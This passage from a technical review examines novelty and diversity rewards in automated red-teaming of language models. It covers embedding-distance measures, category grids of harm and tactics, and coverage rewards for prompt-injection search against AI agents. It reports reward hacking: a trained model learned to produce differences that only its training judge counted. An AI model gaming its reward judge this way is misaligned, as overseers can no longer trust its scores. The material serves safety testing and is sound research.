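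Lee and colleagues found that solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their method, because they restate the conditions, repeat the same set-up and format the answer similarly. The median overlap in single words was 61%, and both measures were much worse at telling approaches apart on problems with more overlap than that.

The other cause is rewording. The team rewrote solutions without changing the approach, at first making only local changes, such as writing $y=mx+b$ as $mx-y+b=0$. These changes alone moved same-approach pairs further apart than the original different-approach pairs. Also changing the whole style of presentation made little additional difference.

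To work at a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions by approach. Its sorting matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, and on all but 2 of the 64 pairs where both people had agreed. The researchers then built matched pairs of four-solution sets, with one set containing one more approach than the other, and checked how often a diversity measure scored that set higher. They tried five measures, including one that counts distinct equations and one that compares solutions step by step.

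The measures did well at distinguishing one approach from two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. Swapping in other embedding models didn't help, and solutions to harder olympiad problems showed the same decline. Most comparisons in a novelty search are of the harder kind, because the search has to judge whether one more prompt adds anything to an already varied archive.

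How well embeddings measure diversity depends partly on the formula applied to them. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 ways of turning a set of embeddings into a diversity score. The three tests varied the number of categories in a data set, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how far apart the categories were. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, on all three tests, and a measure called graph entropy did best overall.

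The choice of formula matters, but the text experiments used Wikipedia topics as categories. A formula can only measure differences that the embedding represents. Lee and colleagues found errors in the distances between individual pairs of solutions, before any formula combined them.

The differences these measures miss have practical value. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got at least one of 16 attempts at a problem right 81.7% of the time when all the attempts followed one approach, and 86.2% of the time when they covered four.

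### Training on a diversity score

Lee and colleagues next tested the effect of adding a diversity score to the reward. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems, first rewarding only correct answers and then, in separate runs, adding one of three diversity rewards. One of these, DQO, rewards a group of solutions whose embeddings point in different directions. The other two are versions of DIVER, which gives each correct solution a bonus either for sharing few word sequences with the other solutions to the problem or for containing equations that the others lack.

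The table gives the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions, as GPT-5.2 counted them.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correct answers only (GRPO) | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO, embeddings | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

All six runs with a diversity reward produced fewer approaches than the base model. Four also produced fewer than ordinary training, and the other two exceeded it by less than 0.1. By Claude Sonnet 5's count, all three of the smaller model's diversity runs produced slightly fewer approaches than ordinary training.

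The comparison with ordinary training is the weaker result. The team repeated the smaller model's training with three random seeds. The averages were 1.61 to 1.75 with a diversity reward and 1.71 without one, and the spreads overlapped. At that size, the rewards evidently didn't help, though there is little sign that they did harm. The gap to the base model was far larger than the variation between seeds.

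Meanwhile, the scores that DIVER rewards went up, although the model was using a narrower set of methods. Between training steps 25 and 100, about 81% of the gain in textual variety came from greater textual differences between solutions that used the same approach.

### A model judge as the reward

If text distance rewards the wrong thing, an obvious alternative is to have a model count the approaches and reward that count. Lee and colleagues tried this on the smaller model. A judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach, and each solution earned a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of its group.

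Suppose all eight solutions to a problem are correct. If the judge puts them in one group, each solution earns 0.35. If it splits them into two groups of four, each solution earns 0.5, whether or not their methods really differ. Anything that leads the judge to split a group therefore raises the reward.

GPT-5.2, which played no part in this training, counted only 1.43 different approaches per 16 solutions afterwards, fewer than after ordinary training. Two other versions of the bonus did little better, at 1.49 and 1.50. The judge that set the reward counted 1.66 to 1.79, about as many as after ordinary training and fewer than in the base model.

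Before training, GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge (2.30 against 2.03), but this order reversed within the first few training steps. With the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus, the count fell by 38% according to GPT-5.2 but by only 18% according to the Qwen judge, which was used in training. The model had apparently learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge counted. The experiment used one training judge and one small model, so it doesn't show how long a stronger judge would remain reliable.

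### From solutions to prompts

The mathematics study looks at solutions to a given problem, not prompts for a target model. The nearest equivalent in prompt search is a set of successful prompts for one request, where the tactic corresponds to the mathematical approach. The measures are much the same. Both causes of error also apply, because prompts for one request share a good deal of text and a writer can reword any of them without changing the tactic.

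The exact figures from the mathematics study probably don't apply to prompt writing. A prompt writer that can choose its own subjects has more room to vary, and embeddings are best at detecting changes of subject. The study's rewards also compared solutions only within a group of eight for the same problem, without an archive like the one Hong and colleagues keep.

The evidence from prompt search is less formal. In the OpenAI comparison, prompts written for the curiosity reward had four times the mean cosine distance of those from plain reinforcement learning, yet Beutel and colleagues found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". They judged this by looking at examples, without blind rating, and the curiosity method was a rival to their own. But the distance was still only a third of that for the untrained writer's prompts, so the score and the human impression don't really conflict. A fourfold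 rise in mean distance does not show that there were four times as many kinds of prompt.

Diversity scores closely follow the reward, as their own writing models show. The model rewarded for overall difference scored slightly higher on overall difference than the model rewarded for difference in style, which scored higher on style. Either model might have scored higher on a third measure.

*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity of two prompts' embeddings dropped by 0.28 to 0.37 when only the request changed, but by just 0.07 to 0.13 when only the tactic changed. A prompt writer that applies one tactic to a hundred requests can therefore look more varied by this measure than one that tries many tactics on a few requests.

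### Rewarding semantic distance alone

An experiment outside prompt search shows what can happen when a reward consists almost entirely of embedding distance. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let copies of a language model talk to one another for hundreds of rounds with no set topic. The conversations kept adding new words, but their embeddings stayed close to where they had started. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes output more random, widened this mismatch. Between temperatures of 0 and 2, the vocabulary of the model Phi-4 grew about 36-fold, while the average embedding distance from the opening rounds fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

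The team then trained Qwen-7B during the conversation to move away from what it had said before. At each turn the model wrote six candidate messages. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithms finite, the reward for each was

$$r=0.7\log(1-s_{\text{recent}})+0.3\log(1-s_{\text{start}})$$

Here $s_{\text{recent}}$ is the similarity to the last two rounds and to the other speakers' current messages, and $s_{\text{start}}$ is the similarity to the first three rounds. A message scores −2.30 if both similarities are 0.9, and −0.36 if both are 0.3. Only a drift penalty kept the model using ordinary language.

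The training increased the measured distances, but the transcripts had broken down into repetitive nonsense. The text moved much further from its opening than it did without the training, and the three separate runs ended up further apart from one another because each repeated different nonsense. When Kong and colleagues measured distance from rounds 11 to 20 instead of the opening, the gain within a run was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. The model had moved far from the opening early and then largely stopped exploring.

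This reward did not test whether a prompt succeeded. Adding that test would exclude most of the nonsense but not rephrasing, because a reworded prompt can succeed as often as the original. DIVER restricts its bonus to correct solutions, yet most of the textual variety the model gained was within approaches it already used.

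## Rewarding new tactics, categories or responses

Rewarding text distance also rewards rewording, because the distance combines a prompt's subject, phrasing, length and tactic into one number. Some designers have therefore used narrower measures of novelty. They remove the subject from the prompt's embedding, label each prompt by category or tactic, or compare the target model's responses. A prompt writer can still earn each of these rewards without finding anything new, though the method depends on the measure.

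### Removing the goal from the embedding

Beutel and colleagues wanted their prompt writer to vary its tactics while pursuing the same goal throughout each series of attempts. A writer rewarded for ordinary embedding distance can earn the reward by drifting to another subject. The team removed that incentive by measuring distance only in the part of the embedding that, ideally, doesn't depend on the goal.

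To find that part, the training program takes the embeddings of all the example prompts in a batch, one for each goal. It treats every direction these examples span as a goal direction, and computes perpendicular vectors of length 1 for them, which form the columns of a matrix $Q$. Subtracting a prompt's projection onto these vectors leaves its style part:

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(x)=\phi(x)-\phi(x)\,QQ^{\top}$$

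The difference score of the latest attempt, $x_T$, then compares style parts only:

$$1-\max_{t<T}\cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(x_T)\big)$$

In two dimensions, suppose the goal lies along the horizontal axis. The projection then removes the first coordinate of every prompt and keeps the second.

| Prompt | Embedding | Difference, whole embedding | Style part | Difference, style only |
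|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempt | (0.96, 0.28) | – | 0.28 | – |
| New attempt that drifts off the goal | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| New attempt that keeps the goal but changes style | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.16 | −0.28 | 2 |

Whole-embedding distance gives the higher score to the attempt that drifts, and the style measure gives it to the attempt that changes style. With only one dimension left, the similarity can only be 1 or −1. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, so their scores vary gradually.

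The example also shows that the measure can fail, because cosine similarity ignores the size of what is left. Two prompts at (0.9998, 0.02) and (0.9998, −0.02) get the maximum difference of 2, although their whole embeddings have a similarity of 0.999. When a prompt contains little beyond its goal, accidental details of its wording can determine the score.

Example prompts also have their own style. If all the examples in a batch share a turn of phrase, the projection removes that too, and the writer gets no reward for changing it. With larger batches, the projection removes more directions. In the two-dimensional case, adding a second example that isn't on the same line as the first would leave nothing after the projection.

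In the safety experiment, the writer rewarded for style difference averaged 0.48 on the style measure, against 0.38 for the writer rewarded for overall difference. For indirect prompt injection, the averages were 0.62 and 0.50. The writer rewarded for style difference had a success rate seven percentage points lower in both experiments. Its gains in style score were no larger than the spread between training runs of the writer rewarded for overall difference, which was 0.14 in both experiments. On prompt injection, a writer with no difference reward scored 0.56. Rewarding style difference probably raises style variety somewhat, but these scores are weak evidence for it, and the style measure uses the same projection as the reward.

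### Rewarding named categories

Another way to separate tactic from subject is to list the possibilities for both. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, cross 14 categories of harm with 11 tactics, one of which is simply a plain request, to make a grid of 154 cells. At each training step, the program picks a cell and asks for a prompt that belongs in it. The reward is

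$$r(c,s,x)=\mathbb{E}_y\big[p(c\,|\,x,y)\;p(s\,|\,x)\;R(x,y)\big]$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is a safety classifier's probability that the response is unsafe, $p(c|x,y)$ is its probability that the response falls in category $c$, and $p(s|x)$ is a judge model's probability that the prompt uses tactic $s$. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the prompt's reward is 0.36. The reward therefore checks that a prompt belongs in its cell, which the grid of Samvelyan and colleagues did not do.

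The system trains four prompt writers, each responsible for some of the tactics, and keeps an archive with a separate store for each cell. It has no novelty reward in the strict sense, since the hundredth good prompt for a cell gets the same reward as the first. Variety comes mainly from requesting prompts for every cell in turn. The kinds of failure and the tactics are fixed in advance.

Wang and colleagues compared this with the GFlowNet method of Lee, Kim and colleagues, which they also used as their own training algorithm. GPT-2 models wrote the prompts. The table gives the share of cells that contained at least one prompt and the average unsafe score of the best prompt in each filled cell. The average scores are the published totals divided by the number of filled cells.

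| Target | Cells filled, GFlowNet | Cells filled, category reward | Average score, GFlowNet | Average score, category reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 96% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75% | 98% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The category reward filled nearly the whole grid, with prompts about as effective per cell as the GFlowNet writer's. The comparison favours the category reward, because the GFlowNet writer had no information about which cells existed. A cell can also count as filled without containing a successful prompt. For Gemma, the original seed prompts filled 12% of the grid with an average score of only about 0.12.

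Much of the gain comes from naming the cell in the writer's instruction. Before any reinforcement learning, a writer trained by imitation to produce prompts for a named cell filled 75% to 83% of the grid, compared with 60% to 73% for one trained on the same prompts without the cell names. The writer given cell names therefore already matched or exceeded the coverage that the GFlowNet writer reached after full training.

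The team checked the tactic labels by having a judge model from another developer relabel every prompt. Total scores fell by 2% to 14%, depending on the method and the target, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. But the new judge chose from the same 11 tactics, and the unsafe scores still came from the classifier used to set the reward.

The grid has no cell for a tactic outside the list. The judge has to pick one of the 11, so a prompt that uses a different tactic ends up under whichever label seems closest, and the archive may discard it if that cell is full. The reward also discourages such prompts. If the judge spreads its probability evenly over three labels that don't quite fit, the prompt can receive at most a third of the reward for an equally successful prompt that clearly uses one listed tactic. A prompt that combines two listed tactics has the same problem. Wang and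 colleagues note that other lists of tactics would change the scores, and leave a systematic comparison to later work.

### Learning the tactics from successful prompts

A designer can have a program build a list from the prompts that worked, instead of fixing one in advance. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *PIPETTE* to search for indirect prompt injections against AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. They train a prompt writer by GRPO and give it a fixed set of goals, so only the tactics can be new.

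After each success, a small language model describes how the prompt redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Another model turns the descriptions into embeddings, the columns of a matrix $X$. Dictionary learning then looks for a small set of components $D$, 32 in this case, from which it can rebuild every description:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_1$$

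The matrix $\Gamma$ holds the weights of the components in each description. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt descriptions, and the second pushes most weights to zero, so each description uses only a few components.

When a new prompt succeeds, the program finds the mixture of components that best matches its description. A larger language model reads the five most heavily weighted components and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the way the prompt works. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the explainability score $E$, and the coverage reward is

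$$r_{\text{cov}}=\text{success}\times(1-E)$$

where success is 0 or 1. A reworded version of a known tactic should have an $E$ near 1 and earn almost nothing, while a tactic that the components can't account for earns close to 1. A prompt also gets an ordinary reward for success, with twice the weight.

The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the old descriptions and adding new ones that scored below 0.5. If it kept only recent descriptions, the writer could return to an abandoned tactic and earn the reward again. However, a tactic that scores 0.6 earns 0.4 but never enters the dictionary, so the writer can keep earning 0.4 for it unless other additions raise its score.

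The reward also doesn't account for combinations of features. Suppose a search for factual errors has already found that the target often answers incorrectly when questions are about facts that have changed or contain a false assumption. A question with both features earns no coverage reward because the two components fully explain it, even if the target fails it for a reason that appears only when the features occur together.

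GRPO's normalisation problem also occurs here, because the program rescales the coverage reward within each group of six prompts. If all six succeed and the dictionary fully explains five of them, the sixth gets an advantage of about 2.24 whether its coverage reward was 0.25 or 1, so a slightly unusual description counts as much as an entirely new tactic.

The method depends on the two language models that describe and rate the prompts, and He and colleagues did not check the ratings against human labels. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a model trained on a judge's count of approaches learned to produce differences that only that judge recognised. A prompt writer could learn to do the same here.

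### Retraining the target as a test of usefulness

Developers search for failures partly so that they can train the target model to avoid them. They can therefore compare two collections of prompts without a diversity score by retraining a copy of the target on each collection, then testing both copies with attacks that neither collection contains.

He and colleagues first tried this on two earlier prompt-writing methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both had some protection against repetition, but it was based on wording, embedding distance or the randomness of tokens, and a prompt-writing model can satisfy such measures by rephrasing. Each method trained for 250 steps on 560 tasks. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful prompts, while RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

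The team then retrained copies of the target on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having them imitate the target's own correct actions on clean inputs. They tested the copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark with three unseen attack methods. Two of the methods keep revising their prompts, for about 250 attempts per task. The table shows the success rate of the most successful attack against each copy, so lower is better. It includes the collection found with the coverage reward.

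| Target and retraining method | RL-Hammer prompts | PISmith prompts | PIPETTE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In the first row, the method that had succeeded on twice as many tasks left the retrained model far more vulnerable. The gap is eight tasks, at 2.5 percentage points each. In the other three rows, the two earlier methods differ by one or two tasks, and in one of those rows PISmith's collection gave better protection. The test is good evidence that a higher success rate need not make a collection more useful, but it doesn't show that higher success generally makes a collection worse.

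He and colleagues suspect that PISmith kept applying the same few tactics to more tasks. To check, they built a dictionary from each collection at successive points in training and measured how well it explained unseen attacks. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. For PISmith, it stopped rising after the first 50 steps. With the coverage reward, the score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B. These scores come from the same unvalidated rating procedure as the reward, and He and colleagues don't claim that narrow tactics were the only cause.

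The coverage reward did not lower the success rate. PIPETTE succeeded at least once on 70.54% of the tasks against Qwen3-4B. Against Llama-3.1-8B it did so on 41.07%, compared with 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer. Its collection gave the best protection in all four rows of the table.

A copy that refuses to do anything would also look well protected, so the team measured how many ordinary tasks each copy still completed. In three of the four settings, the copies trained on PIPETTE's prompts completed more than those trained on the other collections. In the fourth, they were one percentage point behind the copies trained on PISmith's prompts. Training for protection still reduced task completion in some cases. For example, imitation training on PIPETTE's prompts cut Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 40% to 30%.

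It is less certain that the coverage reward caused these gains. PIPETTE used 12 tasks per training step with six attempts each, while the earlier methods used four tasks with 32 or 16 attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a rare behaviour is easier to learn from many small groups of attempts than from a few large ones, so PIPETTE might have found more tactics even without the extra reward. It also collected more prompts, which could have contributed to the gains. A run with the coverage reward removed and everything else unchanged would settle this, but the published component tests cover only the retraining stage.

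That stage, a separate contribution, rewards the target for reasoning about which instructions come from the user, and gives feedback on individual tokens as well as on the final outcome. After the complete procedure, the two revising attacks succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks across three models, compared with 7.5% to 92.5% before. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. The defence results are strong, but they combine the effects of better prompts and better retraining.

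### Novelty in the target's responses

A tester who wants new behaviour could also ignore the prompt and compare responses. For a batch of $n$ responses, such a reward can take the form

$$B_{\text{resp}}(y_i)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(1-\cos(\phi(y_i),\phi(y_j))\big)$$

Rewarding new responses means treating a prompt as new if the target model's response to it is far from the model's other responses. This works in some cases where comparing the text of the prompts fails. "What is 48 + 27?" and a reworded version should both get the answer 75, so rephrasing earns no reward. Changing a question from which planets are larger than Earth to which are smaller can earn one, because the answer changes.

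Hong and colleagues compared their curiosity method with a reward for varied responses. On film reviews, the response-variety reward drew about as many toxic replies as the curiosity method, but its prompts were much less varied. On instructions, its prompts were again less varied and drew fewer toxic replies. Hong and colleagues' explanation is that the reward leads the prompt writer to prompts with varied responses, which the search may already have tried many times.

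The objection is sound for a reward computed within a batch, which has no record of earlier batches. An archive of responses would largely solve this problem, because a repeated prompt would usually get a response close to one already stored and so earn little. The comparison also put the method at a disadvantage, because it measured variety in the prompts, while this reward was meant to increase variety in the target's responses. Hong and colleagues did not report whether the responses became more varied.

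Randomness is a harder problem, because a single prompt that asks for a random word can get a new response every time and keep earning the reward, with or without an archive. Sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing their average embeddings would reduce this effect but would take more queries. Rewarding response distance can also reward new content that involves no new behaviour. For example, 61 + 35 and 48 + 27 have different answers but take the same skill. It can also miss a failure, such as a model naming Sydney instead of Canberra as Australia's capital, because the two names probably have similar embeddings.

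### Counting final answers

For questions with short answers, a program can count responses instead of measuring distances between them. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, do this while training models to solve mathematics problems. Even with a large number of samples, they found fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, few enough to keep a tally. If $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$, the bonus is the familiar one for visit counts:

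$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

An answer counts as new if the model has rarely given it to that question, regardless of how it words the solution. The training program applies the update only to the reasoning before the answer, to keep the model from just writing odd answers.

The plain bonus helped models solve more of the training questions but did not consistently improve their test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it sent the models back to wrong answers too often. Repeating an answer already known to be wrong has no benefit, yet each repeat still earned a bonus. So they subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until its fourth appearance and a penalty after that. Another version instead subtracts the average bonus of the other answers in the batch. Both versions did better on tests.

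They also found that the narrowing spreads from questions the model can solve to those it can't. As ordinary training concentrated the model's answers to the solved questions, the model gave fewer different answers to the unsolved ones than it had before training. A prompt writer that repeats a tactic that works on easy seeds may similarly produce less varied prompts for difficult seeds, where exploration is most needed.

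Counts could suit some prompt searches better than mathematics training. A tester looking for factual errors wants the target to give wrong answers, so a bonus for rare wrong answers would reward what the tester is looking for. The search would have to count answers per seed, because almost every derived prompt is different and would have a count of one. For prompts derived from the question about Australia's capital, the first "Sydney" would earn 1, the fourth would earn 0.5, and the first "Melbourne" would earn 1.

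The method would still reward new answers rather than new weaknesses. A model that adds badly may give a different wrong total each time, so the program would keep rewarding prompts that expose the same weakness. Two unrelated weaknesses can also produce the same wrong answer, and the prompt that exposes the second would then get a smaller reward. Open-ended responses are rarely identical, so the program would first need a way to decide which ones count as the same.

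It is unclear how far anyone has used answer counts in prompt search. In November 2026 Tava listed three methods that reward diversity directly: the curiosity method, Rainbow Teaming and the OpenAI method. None of them counts answers, but the list was not meant as a survey.

### Novelty inside the target

Prompt search has a precedent for measuring novelty in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The elliptical bonus and the nearest-neighbour formulas need only a list of numbers for each text, so a designer can apply them to activations as easily as to embeddings from a separate model. A prompt then counts as new if the target's activations differ enough from those produced by earlier prompts.

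Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a similar reward for the prompt writer in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. It adds a term based on the cosine distances between the target's embeddings of prompts in the same batch. Hong and colleagues cite this paper as the source of the response-variety reward, but the paper describes distances between prompts, so the evidence on response variety comes from Hong's version.

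The method also doesn't need an existing grader. The team first collected a varied sample of the target model's output. For GPT-2-xl, they grouped 80,000 sentences by the activations of the model's last layer and sampled equally from each group. People, or a toxicity classifier in their place, then labelled the sample, and the team trained a grader on the labels. They trained the prompt writer only after this, so they could look at what the target does before deciding what counts as a failure. The search still aimed at one kind of failure, and it compared prompts within a batch instead of with an archive.

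With the distance term, 31% of GPT-2-xl's continuations were toxic, compared with under 1% when it wrote without a prompt. Without the term, the writer repeated almost nothing but two words, and none of the continuations were toxic. In a second experiment, which aimed to elicit false statements from a GPT-3 model, removing the term made 61 of 100 sampled prompts identical. Even with the term, Casper and colleagues saw some mode collapse, and the writers in the second experiment wrote mainly about American politics.

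These tests show that some distance term was necessary, but they don't show that the target's own embeddings are a better basis for it. The team had no access to GPT-3's activations, so in the second experiment they used a separate text encoder, and the term still prevented the worst of the collapse. Other testers who can only send prompts and read responses cannot measure activations either. An unfamiliar internal state also need not lead to unfamiliar behaviour. Gibberish may well produce an unfamiliar state, so a reward based on activations needs a test of success as much as a reward based on text does.

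## Searching for unexpected abilities by task

Nearly every method described so far looks for a failure that its designer named in advance, such as a toxic reply. An open search looks for new tasks instead. It may reveal a failure at a task that looked easy, or an ability that nobody expected the target model to have. Each task needs its own grader, because no single classifier can grade a Sudoku, a legal contract and a joke.

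### Proposing, testing and filtering tasks

Lu, Hu and Clune built such a search in 2025 and called it Automated Capability Discovery. One language model, the "scientist", writes tasks for a target, which can be a copy of the same model. The scientist's weights stay fixed, and only the examples in its instructions change.

Each round starts from an archive of earlier tasks. The program shows the writer one stored task in full, as a seed, with summaries of others, and prompts it for a new one. The writer responds with a short Python program containing two instances of the new task, the instructions for the target, and a scoring function that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the task has an exact answer, the function can check it directly. If the task is to write a short story, the function can call a GPT-4o judge with a list of criteria.

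The program then runs the task on the target and shows the writer the result. The writer can revise the task up to five times, for example to fix a bug or supply missing data. A valid task is acceptable even if the target fails it. The target gets five attempts by default and counts as able if it passes at least 60% of them, so an ability that fails two times in five is scored the same as a reliable one.

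The last step is the novelty check. The program uses an embedding of the task's description to find the five nearest tasks in the archive. GPT-4o then compares the new task with these five and judges whether it is "interestingly new". Embedding distance only selects the tasks to compare, so an old task should fail the check even if it is heavily reworded. The description also records whether the target succeeded, which GPT-4o is instructed to consider among other things, so a task on a familiar subject can enter the archive because of a surprising result.

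### The run on GPT-4o

In the main run, GPT-4o was the writer, the target and the novelty judge. It proposed 5,000 tasks, and 1,330 entered the archive. The share that passed the novelty check declined slowly and was still about 20% at the end. The run cost $450, which is 9 cents per proposal or 34 cents per accepted task.

A clustering program sorted the accepted tasks into 25 groups. GPT-4o passed every task in the groups for legal drafting, recipes and dialogue, but only 70% of those in puzzles and 55% of those in advanced mathematics. Based on the groups' pass rates, it failed about 140 tasks in all.

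Lu, Hu and Clune picked out the most surprising results by hand. For example, GPT-4o failed at a simple calculation. Told to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it gave 10 instead of 12. In one of the successes, it correctly worked out which of five neighbours with different houses, drinks and pets drinks water and which owns the zebra.

That success is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 15 clues match, in the same order, a puzzle that the magazine *Life International* printed in 1962, with the solution following a year later. Lu, Hu and Clune searched the web for each example to rule out easy memorisation, but they evidently missed this one.

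They also ran the search with a weaker target and with a different writer.

| Prompt writer | Target | Tasks accepted | Share of 5,000 proposals | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 27% | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 28% | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 57% | 46 |

GPT-4o judged novelty in all three runs. Changing the target hardly affected the count, but changing the writer more than doubled it. Claude's proposals were more unusual, but they had their own recurring themes. Nine of the 46 clusters have "quantum" in their names, and these hold 633 tasks, over a fifth of the total. Quantum-inspired music, storytelling and linguistics probably don't test three different abilities.

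Llama3-8B failed some very easy tasks, such as rotating a three-by-three grid. In two of the published failures it repeated itself endlessly, once on a zebra-style logic puzzle and once on an addition puzzle where letters stand for digits. The archive lists these as separate tasks, but both failures probably come from the same weakness.

Newer models have long surpassed all of these, so the individual results don't show what current models can do. Lu, Hu and Clune suggested OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the next targets, but nobody seems to have published a run of the system on a current frontier model.

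Its main descendant, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), uses the same kind of task writing for a different purpose, breeding new models by merging the weights of existing ones. The program compares each proposed task with its three nearest neighbours before a judge model rules on it, and asks for harder or easier versions of a task depending on how many models pass. It also removes tasks that no model can solve, since many of those are impossible. Removing them makes sense for breeding models, but a tester who did the same would lose every task that exposes a weakness all the models share.

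### What training the writer would change

A reinforcement-learning version could keep this loop and use the novelty verdict as a reward. Training would make the writer more likely to propose the kinds of task that had passed, so it would not depend on examples in its instructions.

The designer would also have to decide which results to reward. Rewarding the target's failures makes it easiest for the writer to succeed with unsolvable tasks or broken scoring functions, while rewarding successes favours trivial tasks. Another option is to reward surprising results. A separate model would predict the target's result before each test, and the writer would earn $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual result. If it gave the target a 95% chance of passing, a failure would earn 3.0 and a pass 0.05. The predictor has to be separate because a writer that made its own predictions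 could earn the reward by making bad ones. Broken tasks would still earn high rewards, so the tasks would need much stricter validity checks than those from an untrained writer.

The writer could also learn to exploit the novelty judge, as the model did in Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

Nobody seems to have published a trained version that looks for unexpected abilities and failures in a separate target. The nearest published system is for mathematics. Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSIR*, train one model both to write problems and to solve them, starting from the single problem "What is 1+1?" For each stored problem it receives as a seed, the model writes a group of new ones, then attempts each several times. A new problem $q$ earns the reward

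$$r(q)=\alpha\,s_{\text{solve}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{length}}+\gamma\,\min_{q'}\text{dist}(q,q')+\delta\,s_{\text{format}}$$

The first term is highest for problems of medium difficulty and zero for those that are too easy or too hard. The second rewards problems with long solutions. The third is the novelty reward, the cosine distance from $q$ to the nearest problem in the archive. The last rewards the correct format.

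Kwan and colleagues report that the novelty reward nearly doubles the number of mathematical concepts the problems cover. Training raised average scores on seven mathematics tests by 3.6 points for ordinary chat models and 3.1 points for reasoning models. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to write a widening range of tasks, at least in a subject whose concepts the writer can list.

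A tester would need to change the reward before using it. The program has no answer key, so it treats the most common answer as correct and measures difficulty by how many attempts agree with it. If all the attempts give the same wrong answer, the problem looks too easy and gets a solvability score of zero, even though a tester wants to find mistakes that a model makes every time.

### What counts as interesting

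The phrase "interestingly new" comes from research on agents that keep learning new tasks without a final goal. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2024) describe an interesting task as roughly one that is worth learning and sufficiently different from those the agent has mastered. A reward for learning progress doesn't capture this, because an agent can make progress forever on slight variations, such as laying out cutlery in new arrangements. Formulas for novelty also reward superficial differences.

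Zhang and colleagues therefore use a language model to pick out interesting tasks. People write a great deal about what they find interesting or boring, and a model trained on that writing can imitate their judgement. In one experiment, an agent in a simplified version of Minecraft had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that it could never complete. The boring tasks were repeats with a number changed, such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of one. GPT-3 classified tasks by whether they were interesting, and the program multiplied the weight of those it classified as uninteresting by 0.001.

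If the agent were making equal progress on all 105 possible tasks, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would give the interesting ones 14% of the practice. Adding a perfect judge of which tasks are interesting would raise that to over 99%. In the experiments, agents trained with GPT-3's judgement did better than those trained on learning progress alone. But the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, so the test mainly shows that GPT-3's judgement was useful under their definition.

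A task that would bore a learner can still matter to a tester. A model may add three numbers correctly but fail with thirty. If the judge dismisses the longer sum as a repeat, the tester will miss the point where the ability breaks down. Kelly and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency among nearly identical easy prompts.

A model's verdict also depends on what models rate as unremarkable. GPT-4o would be unlikely to propose a three-step calculation as a test of itself if it predicted that any model could do it. Once someone has proposed and run such a task, the judge has the recorded failure as a reason to accept it. The larger risk is that the writer never proposes the task, so the judge never assesses it. When the same model is writer, target and judge, the three roles probably share many such blind spots.

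Lu, Hu and Clune tried two ways of automating the choice of surprising results. They asked GPT-4o to predict which tasks people would find surprising, but it sometimes chose trivial successes and missed failures that had surprised them. They also asked crowd workers, who marked around 37% of the tasks as surprising, far too many for a shortlist.

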